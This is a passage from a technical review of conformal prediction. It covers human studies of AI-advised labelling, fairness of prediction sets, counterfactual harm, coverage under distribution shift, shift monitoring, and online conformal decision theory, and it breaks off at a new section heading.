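Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, used a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. Their 600 participants saw either no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten, or a 95% conformal set. The top-one and top-ten displays included the model's confidence scores, but the conformal sets did not. Each participant labelled 16 images, and 12 of these had heavy blur, snow or frost added, unlike anything in the calibration data. The 95% guarantee therefore did not apply to these 12 images, but the sets grew so much that they still contained the right label for at least 90% of the images in the study.

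Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top prediction, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The differences were much larger for some kinds of damaged image. "Easy" and "hard" refer to difficulty for the model.

| Damaged images | Average set size | No predictions | Top one | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 to 28 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
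| Hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, a short list with confidence scores was more useful than a conformal set. On hard images, the top ten labels included the right one for only 60% of the images in the second row and 20% in the third. People who relied on a bad list could do worse than people with no list. Conformal sets avoided this problem, but sets of 91 labels were no better than no predictions. Each of the two hard rows is based on only ten images, so part of the difference between them may be due to the particular images used.

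Coverage also didn't ensure that people chose the right label. When people with conformal sets mislabeled undamaged images, the right label was in the set 60% of the time. Participants overestimated the value of the sets. They would have paid an average of $1.78 to use them in another round, although the sets had raised their earnings by only about $1.

### Equal coverage, unequal help

Coverage can differ between groups, and calibrating each group separately removes the difference. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, suspected that this would make the groups benefit less equally. Suppose a single threshold gives 95% coverage for a group whose cases are easy for the model and 85% for a group whose cases are hard. Bringing both to 90% requires larger sets for the hard group and smaller sets for the easy one. If people choose better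 from smaller sets, this change helps the easy group and harms the hard one.

They tested this with another 600 participants and three tasks: guessing a person's occupation from a photograph, guessing it from a biography, and recognizing the emotion in a recorded voice. They grouped the people in the data by age for the photographs and by gender for the other two tasks, then compared the odds of a right answer with and without sets for each group. The last two columns of the table show the improvement in the group that gained most divided by the improvement in the group that gained least, so 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

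| Task | Coverage gap, ordinary sets | Coverage gap, equalized | Size gap, ordinary sets | Size gap, equalized | Help ratio, ordinary sets | Help ratio, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 labels | 3.16 labels | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 labels | 0.43 labels | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 labels | 0.71 labels | 1.01 | 1.28 |

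Equalizing coverage across groups widened the gap in how much the prediction sets helped each group in all three tasks. With equalized coverage, the odds of a right answer about a photograph rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people, though the fall was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead.

The three tasks gave consistent results, which is good evidence that equalizing coverage can backfire, but the evidence that set size is the cause is weaker. The trial also included a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size. On biographies, its sets for women and men differed in average size by only 0.01 labels, yet the help ratio was 1.34, about the same as with equalized coverage. Either something besides set size matters, or 50 people per condition are too few to measure these ratios precisely.

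These trials also count every wrong answer equally. When sets are the same size for every group, those for the harder group generally leave out the correct answer more often. For a doctor who uses sets to avoid sending home patients with COVID-19, those extra errors could matter more than a few points of average accuracy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, replaced the participants with a language model so that they could compare more methods and data sets. As in the earlier results, help was less equal under equalized coverage than under ordinary sets. Across their experiments, help tended to be more equal when set sizes were more equal, but equalizing coverage often made it less equal. They favour a method that clusters labels of similar difficulty and calibrates one threshold per cluster, using data from all groups together. However, reproducing the order of two methods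 is only a limited check on the language model, and people may respond differently to the newer methods. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce disparities while keeping a coverage guarantee for each group.

### When a set turns a right answer into a wrong one

Prediction sets can raise a doctor's accuracy and still harm some patients. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 77 of 100 patients correctly, and using the sets corrects 12 mistakes but introduces 4 new ones. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the doctor misdiagnoses four patients he or she would have diagnosed correctly without the sets.

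In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say that a prediction set causes counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the set. They study systems that require the person to choose from the set. Earlier work found that people are more accurate under this restriction than when they may choose any label, but the restriction guarantees a mistake whenever the set omits the true label. The set contains the model's most probable label and every other label with a probability of at least 1 − λ. At λ = 1 it contains all labels, so the person in effect decides alone.

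Counting these cases directly requires knowing how the same person would answer the same case both with and without the set. Straitouri and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming counterfactual monotonicity, which means that a person who picks the right label from one set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. Answering alone amounts to choosing from the set of all labels, so anyone who is right alone would also be right with any set that contains the true label. Harm then occurs exactly when the person is right alone and the set omits the true label. Researchers can check this from records of unaided answers, without first exposing anyone to the system.

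This loss is 0 or 1 and never rises with λ, so conformal risk control can keep its expected value at or below α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the system can use the smallest λ at which at most four cases show harm. Ordinary conformal prediction would allow at most four misses of any kind. Harm control is less strict because it doesn't count misses on cases the person would have got wrong anyway.

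Counterfactual monotonicity is plausible but impossible to verify. It could fail if a shorter list drew attention to a wrong answer the person would otherwise not have considered. The researchers therefore also use a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, which concerns only success rates. Under this assumption, for any case, people are at least as likely to pick the right label from a smaller set that contains it as from a larger one. An experiment can test this by giving different people sets of different sizes. In 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants who labelled noisy photographs, the assumption held as long as the images were not too easy. There were too few answers to check each image separately, so the researchers pooled images of similar difficulty.

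The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm. Suppose a person alone gets 77 of 100 images right, and the sets omit the true label for 5 images, 3 of which the person would have got right. The harm is then at least 3%. On the other 95 images, the person makes 21 mistakes alone and, under the assumption, at most 21 expected mistakes with the sets. But those mistakes could all be on images the person would have got right alone, so the harm could be as high as 3% + 21% = 24%.

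The experiments had the same problem. On the noisiest images, people alone were right 77.1% of the time, and with one image classifier the upper limit on harm was about 23% at every λ, even λ = 1, where there is no harm. So under the weaker assumption, the method could not have certified a harm rate of 5% for that classifier.

Under the stronger assumption, every λ below 1 caused some harm on these images, and the harm at the most accurate λ exceeded a 1% limit. The conflict between accuracy and harm was minimal on less noisy images. These results come from one collection of photographs with 16 labels, and the definition of harm treats every mistake as equally harmful. The researchers leave weighting mistakes by their consequences to future work.

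### What coverage is worth to the person deciding

Hullman and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure of decisions. A doctor who treats a patient for the most probable disease may have decided well even if the patient turns out to have a rarer one. If the rarer disease is much more dangerous, a good doctor may plan for it even though it is improbable. Hullman and colleagues would instead measure how much a prediction set can reduce the expected loss of an ideal decision-maker. That reduction also depends on the losses, on what the person already knows and on how the person uses the set, so the coverage rate alone doesn't determine it.

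*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users, an expert who recognizes the right label whenever it is in the set and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. Suppose one method produces sets of ten labels with 95% coverage, and another produces single labels with 80% coverage. Both users are right 80% of the time with the second method. Switching to the first raises the expert's accuracy to 95% but lowers the guesser's to 9.5%.

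An expert may also have information that the model lacks. Suppose the sets miss the true diagnosis for 50 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of these misses are among the 100 patients who tell the doctor that a relative has COVID-19. Coverage is 95% overall but only 60% for those 100. A model given only the X-rays can't identify these patients, but the doctor can, and should trust their sets less than other patients'.

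This makes it hard to say who should benefit from prediction sets. Hullman and colleagues show that a person who fully understood how the X-ray relates to the diagnosis would learn nothing from a set, while it makes little sense to put someone without that understanding in charge. Sets could still help a knowledgeable person who is short of time, since checking five diagnoses takes less effort than checking a thousand.

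The main reply is that coverage has a clear use for an agent who wants a guarantee about bad cases. That agent can use the max-min rule, as Kiyani and colleagues showed, or Wang and Dobriban's rule for expected loss. Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be reasonable in medicine. They also cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, which is close to what a max-min agent does.

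The human trials don't test this reply. Cresswell's and Zhang's teams rewarded participants for each right label. If a right label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, every label has a worst-case value of 0 when the set contains two or more, so the max-min rule gives no reason to prefer any of them. A proper test would offer a safe but less rewarding action, such as ordering more tests, and would count serious mistakes separately from mild ones. It should also involve experts, since these trials recruited members of the public.

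## When calibration data no longer resemble the case at hand

Every guarantee so far requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. A hospital can lose exchangeability by buying a new scanner, admitting patients from another region, or keeping the same threshold for several years. The software still labels its sets "90%", but their true coverage may be very different.

### The step that fails

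In the earlier example with 19 calibration X-rays, the set misses the true condition when the new patient's score is one of the two highest of the 20. Only exchangeability guarantees that the new score is as likely as any other to be one of those two, which gives a 10% chance of a miss. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure how unequal these chances can become. The set misses more than 10% of the time if the model makes larger errors on the new patients, and less often if they are easier to diagnose.

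The equality can fail when cases are dependent, even if they all come from the same population. If all 19 calibration X-rays show one patient and have almost identical scores, the threshold is roughly that patient's score. A second patient is as likely to score above it as below it, so coverage is about 50%.

### Inputs, outcomes and time

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) illustrates the main kinds of change with a model that predicts sepsis from health records. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. An influx of young adults would be harmless, because the training data contain many of them and their risk is easy to predict, but a shift to a much older population than the one in the training data would be harmful. Under concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, if a new microbial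 strain is especially severe in children, a child's record indicates a higher risk than it used to.

Under label shift, outcomes become more or less common, while patients with a given outcome look the same as before. During a COVID-19 wave, for example, the X-rays of COVID-19 patients may not change, but an ambiguous X-ray is now more likely to come from a COVID-19 patient. A correction based only on the mix of X-rays is therefore not enough.

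Any of these changes can happen suddenly, at a changepoint, or build up gradually as drift.

### How much coverage a change can cost

Barber and colleagues measure change by total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data.

Imagine swapping the new case with calibration case i. If the cases are exchangeable, the swap leaves the distribution of the whole sequence unchanged. Otherwise, let dᵢ be the total-variation distance between the sequence before and after the swap. Each calibration case gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the user fixes in advance, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The threshold is the score at which the cases at or below it hold a share 1 − α of the total weight. Then

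coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Swapping calibration case i with the new case changes the probability of any event, including a miss, by at most dᵢ. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every calibration case a weight of 1.

If 1,000 independent calibration patients are ordered by arrival, the distribution might drift by at most 0.0001 from each patient to the next. The distribution for a patient who arrived k places before the new one then differs from the new patient's by at most 0.0001 × k. The coverage loss is at most 0.0002 times the weighted average of k.

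| Weights | Weighted average of k | Largest loss of coverage | Guaranteed coverage, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 500 | 10 points | 80% |
| 1% smaller for each step into the past | 99 | 2 points | 88% |

Giving older cases less weight makes the prediction set uninformative when α is very small. The weights on past cases add up to only about 99, so the new case, with a weight of 1, holds about a hundredth of the total. For any α below 0.01, the set must therefore contain every outcome, even if the hospital has decades of records.

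A sudden change is harder to correct for. If it happened k patients ago, the same shrinking weights limit the coverage loss to 0.99ᵏ, or about 37 percentage points after 100 patients and 5 after 300.

In practice nobody knows the distances, so the bound can guide the choice of weights but can't certify a particular coverage level. It is also additive, so a loss of 2 percentage points can raise a miss rate of 0.1% to as much as 2.1%. However, the distances only need to compare nonconformity scores. If a new scanner prints a logo in the corner of every X-ray, the logo distinguishes all the new images from the old ones, so the distance between the images is 1. But if the logo doesn't affect the model's output, the scores have the same distribution as before and coverage doesn't fall.

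Barber and colleagues tested the shrinking weights on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states in the late 1990s. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the 3,444 values and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9%.

They also predicted how the Democratic vote in American counties changed between 2016 and 2020, using counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest. Coverage was 74.3% without weights. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations raised it to 82.0%, and fitting the prediction model with the same weights raised it to 84.0%. The remaining gap suggests that similar demographics did not make the counties close enough to exchangeable.

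### From lost coverage to added harm

If a change lowers coverage by up to Δ, the miss rate can be as high as α + Δ. For losses between 0 and B, the earlier bound becomes

expected loss ≤ expected worst loss inside the set + B(α + Δ).

The first term refers to the new population, but the hospital can estimate it without knowing anyone's diagnosis because it depends only on the sets and the chosen actions. The change in coverage adds at most BΔ. Under the tenfold loss matrix, where B = 100, the drift example adds at most 10 per patient with equal weights and at most 2 with shrinking weights. At α = 0.05, even the smaller increase raises the possible contribution of misses from 5 to 7, which is more than the largest loss from testing everybody.

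Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the matching result for methods that calibrate on losses directly. The loss still has to be one that never rises with caution. If the calibration weights add up to N, the agent uses the smallest λ at which

N/(N+1) × weighted average calibration loss + B/(N+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss is then at most α plus B times the same weighted sum of distances. With weights that shrink by 1% per step, N never exceeds 99. For B = 100, the agent can't use an α below 1, however long it collects data, because a changing world leaves it too few relevant cases to rule out rare catastrophes.

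Farinhas and colleagues simulated a program that lists which of ten labels apply at each of 2,000 time steps. The loss was the share of true labels the program left out, and the target was 0.2.

| Data | Average loss, equal weights | Average loss, shrinking weights |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two sudden changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

These are averages over the whole run. After a sudden change, the weighted method took some time to return to the target, though less than the standard method.

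### Reweighting old cases to match new ones

Giving older calibration cases less weight helps when the form of the change is unknown, as long as recent cases resemble the new one. If the agent knows exactly how the inputs have changed, it can restore full coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) does this with importance weights, which measure how much more likely each calibration case's input is in the new population than in the old one.

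A hypothetical hospital has 50 calibration patients, 40 under 65 and 10 older. A second hospital wants to use the prediction sets, but only 20% of its patients are under 65 and 80% are older. Within each age group, X-rays and diagnoses have the same distribution at both hospitals. The importance weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a younger patient and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for an older one. The model does worse on older patients, who have the four highest scores.

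At α = 0.1, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 46th smallest score as its threshold, which leaves those four patients above it. The resulting prediction sets cover all the younger calibration patients but only six of the ten older ones. If the same rates held at the second hospital, coverage there would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%.

Under the weighted method, the new patient and the calibration patients above the threshold can together hold at most 10% of the total weight. The calibration patients' weights sum to 40 × 0.25 + 10 × 4 = 50. A new older patient adds 4, which raises the total to 54 and sets the limit at 5.4. With even one older calibration patient above the threshold, the combined weight would be 8, so the threshold has to be the highest of the 50 scores. A new younger patient adds only 0.25, which sets the limit at 5.025. One older calibration patient can then be above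 the threshold, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

This works because, if we pool all 51 patients without knowing which one is new, each older patient is 4/0.25 = 16 times as likely as each younger one to be the new case. The new score is therefore a random draw from the 51 scores, with probabilities proportional to the importance weights, and it falls in the top 10% of the weight at most 10% of the time.

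The guarantee needs more data than it might seem from the count of 50 cases. Their effective sample size is about 15 by a common formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. At α = 0.05, an older patient's own weight exceeds the limit of 2.7, so the set must contain every condition.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to shift two of the five input variables and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true importance weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Weighting also made coverage vary more from split to split, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

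### When the weights are wrong

An agent rarely knows the importance weights. The usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires no outcomes from the new population. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1−p). In the wing experiment, weights from two such classifiers gave 91.0% coverage.

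Those data had only five variables, yet one of the classifiers sometimes reported a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. Aldirawi and colleagues point out that cutting off large weights makes the estimated loss less variable but generally biases it. They also note that a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights would have to account for errors in the weights, which their proof doesn't do.

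The worst case is a new input unlike anything in the calibration data. If the first hospital had never treated anyone over 65, the true weight of an older patient would be infinite, and a conservative method would return every condition. But an estimated weight is usually finite, so the doctor could get a small set that isn't based on any comparable patients.

With images or genetic data, a classifier can often tell two sources apart almost perfectly, which makes the weights extreme. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues say that the difficulty of computing weights has limited the practical use of these methods. The weights can still be easy to compute when the shift has a simple cause. In the two-hospital example, only the mix of ages has changed, so two proportions are enough to compute the weights even though the X-rays are complicated.

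Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, have a more general solution. They let the threshold vary with the input and fit it with the same lopsided penalty that Gibbs and colleagues used for overlapping groups. A second penalty pulls the threshold function, up to a constant factor, towards the importance weight r. For a function h, the average of (h − r)² over the old data equals

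average of h² over old data − 2 × average of h over new data + a constant.

The middle term follows because weighting the old data by r makes its distribution match that of the new data. Both averages use only inputs, not outcomes, so nobody has to compute r. Coverage can still fall short if no threshold function in the family is close to r, or if there are too few cases.

The method was tested on microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, each of which served once as the new population. The task was to recognize which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received.

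| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage, in points |
|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | 1.56 |
| Estimated weights combined with a model of the scores | 2.62 |
| Estimated weights | 4.03 |
| Protection against the worst nearby distribution | 5.25 |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 5.36 |

On these images, estimated weights removed only about a quarter of the error. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports no improvement from weights when predicting sets of pancreatic tumour types for a new group of patients. Coverage was 84.7% with and without them, against a target of 95%. The relation between genes and tumour type may differ between the groups, which weights for the inputs can't correct, but badly estimated weights would give the same result.

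### Coverage in other hospitals and other years

Several recent studies measured coverage after a real change in the data. The five kidney-disease models in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* reached between 80% and 98% coverage on patients from the original source, but only between 21% and 25% on a second cohort. If a miss in the second cohort could cause a loss of 100, misses could add almost 80 to the average loss, compared with 10 at the 90% coverage target.

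Coverage doesn't always fall sharply when the calibration data differ from the case at hand. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that predict death from sepsis on four groups of patients, leaving each group out of the calibration data in turn. A model that used the activity of whole biological pathways had 91.0% coverage on average. Models that used individual genes fell well short of 90%, although they separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well. A hospital that checked only the usual accuracy measures would therefore have missed the shortfall in coverage.

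When coverage is low, the amount of harm can vary widely. *The dashboard says “perfect”* reports on network-attack detection software that the researchers trained on one year's data and tested on another's. The coverage target was again 90%. The software abstains unless the prediction set contains exactly one label.

| Training year → test year | Coverage | Abstentions | Accuracy when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
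| 2017 → 2018 | 15.3% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| 2018 → 2017 | 26.3% | 53.8% | 42.3% |

In the first row, the program acts on 15.6% of cases and is right in 97.9% of those, and these correct actions account for all of the 15.3% coverage. The program doesn't act on the other sets, which almost never contain the right label. In the second row, coverage is higher, but more than half of the program's actions are wrong.

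Abstaining also helped in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*. A statistical test showed that 789 lymphoma samples differed from the original data. The classifier alone got 129 of them wrong, while the version that could refer uncertain cases to an expert got 26 wrong. The coverage guarantee no longer applied after the shift, so this reduction shows only how the classifier behaved on these samples.

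### Betting against exchangeability

A hospital can watch for such changes while using the model. For each new patient whose diagnosis has been confirmed, it computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. If the patients are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of low values means the model is doing unusually badly.

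A conformal test martingale combines the p-values by betting on them. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. It bets on low values by multiplying its money by 1.5 − p after each patient. If the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, and no betting strategy makes money on average. If every p-value were 0.2, the money would grow by 30% per patient and pass 100 units after 18 patients. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville implies that, if there has been no change, the probability of the money ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, even if the monitoring never ends.

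An ordinary martingale also responds to harmless changes. In a medical-spending experiment by Prinster and colleagues, a covariate shift increased coverage, but the martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH therefore runs two monitors. The first tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the second starts using importance weights, so it tests whether a covariate shift with the estimated weights can explain the new scores.

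| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the weighted monitor detected a concept shift in the spending data after an average of 116 cases, while a method that tracked the miss rate directly needed 537. On two other data sets, the monitor needed 190 and 173 cases, and the direct method needed 603 and 803. If the shift lowers coverage by 20 points and B = 100, misses during the first 116 cases can still add as much as 2,320 to the total loss, and more if diagnoses take time to confirm.

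If the monitor adds each new score to the comparison pool, scores from after the change gradually make later ones look normal and the evidence fades, as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains. A fixed pool avoids this, but an unlucky pool makes all later p-values slightly too low, so the money can grow without any change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed pool, so it reports its low false-alarm rate as an experimental result, without a proof. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the error in the pool.

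Some warning signs can be detected without outcome data. In the network study, the share of abstentions rose sharply in all twelve trials, up to nine times its normal level. However, this share can't reveal a pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same. The distribution of prediction sets then stays the same too, so the share of abstentions doesn't change even as the sets become wrong.

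### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't repair the prediction sets. Until the hospital knows more, the cautious response is to choose an action whose loss is tolerable whichever condition a patient has. Here, that means ordering tests for every X-ray patient. An agent without such an action can hand the decision to a person.

The next step depends on the kind of shift. After a covariate shift, the old outcomes are still informative, and reweighting the old data may be enough if they include cases similar to the new ones. A concept shift makes the old outcomes misleading, so the hospital has to collect new ones. With α = 0.05, it needs at least 19 new cases before it can exclude any condition.

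Recalibration on new outcomes works well if the new population stays the same. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated a classifier on 1,000 labelled images from an outside collection and tested it on another 1,000. Coverage was 90.2% at a 90% target and 94.6% at a 95% target. Recalibration did not improve the model itself, and at the 95% target, 6.4% of the sets contained several cell types, compared with none on the original test data. In the sepsis study, calibration on outcomes from the new patients also brought every model's coverage close to 90%. If the population keeps changing, the agent can instead adjust its caution after each observed loss.

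### What "assumption-free" leaves out

Conformal prediction relies on an assumption about the data, though people sometimes call it assumption-free. *Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), states that validity "only requires the exchangeability assumption". Exchangeability places little restriction on the shape of the data, but it is a strong assumption about the world because it requires the future to resemble the past. Methods that relax it rely on other assumptions instead.

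| Method | Change it can handle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Any change that leaves heavily weighted cases similar to the new one | A good guess about which cases are similar |
| Importance weights | Covariate shift | Correct weights and old cases like the new ones |
| Joshi and colleagues' method | Covariate shift | Inputs from the new population and a suitable family of thresholds |
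| Recalibration | Any change that has finished | Outcomes from the new population |

Every method needs such requirements. For any procedure that uses only old outcomes and sometimes excludes a diagnosis, there could be a new population in which the X-rays look exactly as before but every patient whose set excludes any diagnosis has one of the excluded diagnoses. Coverage among those patients would be zero. Barber and colleagues also note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution unrelated to the old one.

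In *WATCH*, Prinster and colleagues give a formula for the right weights under any joint distribution of the cases. But to use it in full generality, an agent would have to know that distribution and sum its values over every possible order of the cases.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard importance weighting also requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance and not depend on the calibration data. This condition holds when a hospital serves a new district, but fails when an agent calibrates its policy and then uses it to choose which cases it encounters.

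## Adjusting caution online: conformal decision theory

An agent that sees the result of each decision can respond to change without knowing what kind of change it is. It becomes more cautious after a bad result and slightly less cautious after a good one. The guarantees do not require exchangeability, but they limit the average loss over a whole run, which is weaker than limiting the loss on the next case.

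### Widening the set after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, applied this idea to prediction sets. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps the target miscoverage level α fixed but builds each set with a working level αₜ, which changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Lowering the level makes the next set larger. Nine hits offset one miss, so the level holds steady only if about one set in ten misses.

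The working level αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the set contains every outcome and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. This bound limits how far the number of misses can differ from its target. If the working level starts at 0.1, the number of misses in T cases differs from T/10 by at most 181, whatever the data.

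For daily data, this guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of 10% only after 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years. In practice the method adapts much faster. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed detailed results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each set had an independent 10% chance of missing. Coverage strayed far from 90% when the level was fixed, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

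### Adjusting the decision itself

A missed outcome matters to an agent only if it leads to a worse action. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore built no set and adjusted the conservatism parameter λ of the decision directly. Their conformal controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 after each decision and updates λ:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(lossₜ − ε)

The target average loss is ε, and η is the step size. (The original paper reverses the signs, so a smaller λ is more cautious.) The paper also describes a batch version for exchangeable calibration data, which is conformal risk control.

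The doctor in the earlier example sends a patient home only if the model gives normal lungs a probability above λ, and orders tests for everyone else. The loss is 1 if a sick patient goes home and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1, each sick patient sent home raises λ by 0.098 and every other patient lowers it by 0.002, so it takes 49 other patients to offset one loss.

### Why the average stays bounded

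Adding up the first t updates cancels all the intermediate values of λ, which leaves

λₜ₊₁ − λ₁ = η × (total loss − εt).

Dividing by ηt gives the average loss:

average loss = ε + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηt).

This identity holds for any sequence of losses. The average loss can be far above ε only if λ has risen a long way, so an upper bound on λ also bounds the average.

The ceiling comes from the theorem's one assumption, that the decisions are eventually safe. There must be a level λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens. K allows for actions that take time to work, such as braking. In the doctor's case, λ_safe is 1, because no probability exceeds 1, so everybody gets tests. K is also 1, because the tests protect the next patient.

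Under this assumption λ never exceeds λ_safe + Kη. One update raises λ by at most η, so before passing that ceiling for the first time, λ must have been above λ_safe for K steps. But the average loss over those K steps was at most ε, so λ ended them no higher than it began. It must already have been above the ceiling K steps earlier, which contradicts this being the first time. Putting the ceiling into the identity gives

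average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/t,

provided λ₁ is at most λ_safe + η.

Suppose the doctor starts at λ₁ = 0, where almost everybody goes home. Then λ_safe − λ₁ = 1, and with η = 0.1 the excess is at most (10 + 1)/t = 11/t. The share of patients who are sick and go home is therefore at most 13% after 100 patients, 3.1% after 1,000 and 2.11% after 10,000. The number of such patients is at most 0.02t + 11, or 0.02t + 1 if the doctor starts at λ₁ = 1, where everybody gets tests. If each of these mistakes causes a loss of 100, as under the tenfold loss matrix, the bound on their total loss is 1,000 higher when the doctor starts at λ₁ = 0.

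The doctor can use the rule without knowing λ_safe, and needs it only to work out how large the excess could be. The bound contains no probabilities and holds for every sequence of patients, including one that an opponent picks to make the rule fail.

### A robot among pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated robot crossing a busy junction. The pedestrians came from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos, so they could not react to the robot. At each moment the robot predicted where people would walk and planned a path that balanced progress towards its goal against distance from the nearest predicted person, with λ as the weight on distance. The loss was the negative of the actual distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres.

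The comparison method used adaptive conformal inference to draw regions around the predicted positions, then planned a path that avoided them.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Adaptive sets, fastest setting | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.77 m |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
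| Controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |
| Controller, η = 500 | 17.3 s | No | 1.12 m | 3.99 m |
| Controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

With a large enough step size, the controller reached the goal in about 17 seconds, versus about 25 using adaptive sets. The sets grew after any wrong prediction, even one about a pedestrian far from the robot's path, and sometimes blocked every route, whereas the controller reacted only when somebody was close.

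At η = 50, the robot collided with a person although its average distance, 3.3 metres, was well above the target. The nearest person was within 0.87 metres for 5% of the time, but long stretches in open space raised the average. The robot that ignored people also met the target, with an average of more than 4 metres. The guarantee therefore did not distinguish safe planners from dangerous ones in this scene. At larger step sizes, the robot avoided collisions because λ rose quickly when somebody came near, which the theorem does not guarantee. All the runs used the same scene, starting point and goal.

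The bound would be more useful if the loss were 1 whenever somebody was within a metre of the robot and 0 otherwise, because the controller would then limit the share of time the robot spends that close to people. But the decisions would have to be eventually safe for this loss. Standing still does not ensure that, because pedestrians can walk into a stopped robot, as sometimes happened when the adaptive sets left it no route.

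### A conveyor belt and a trading program

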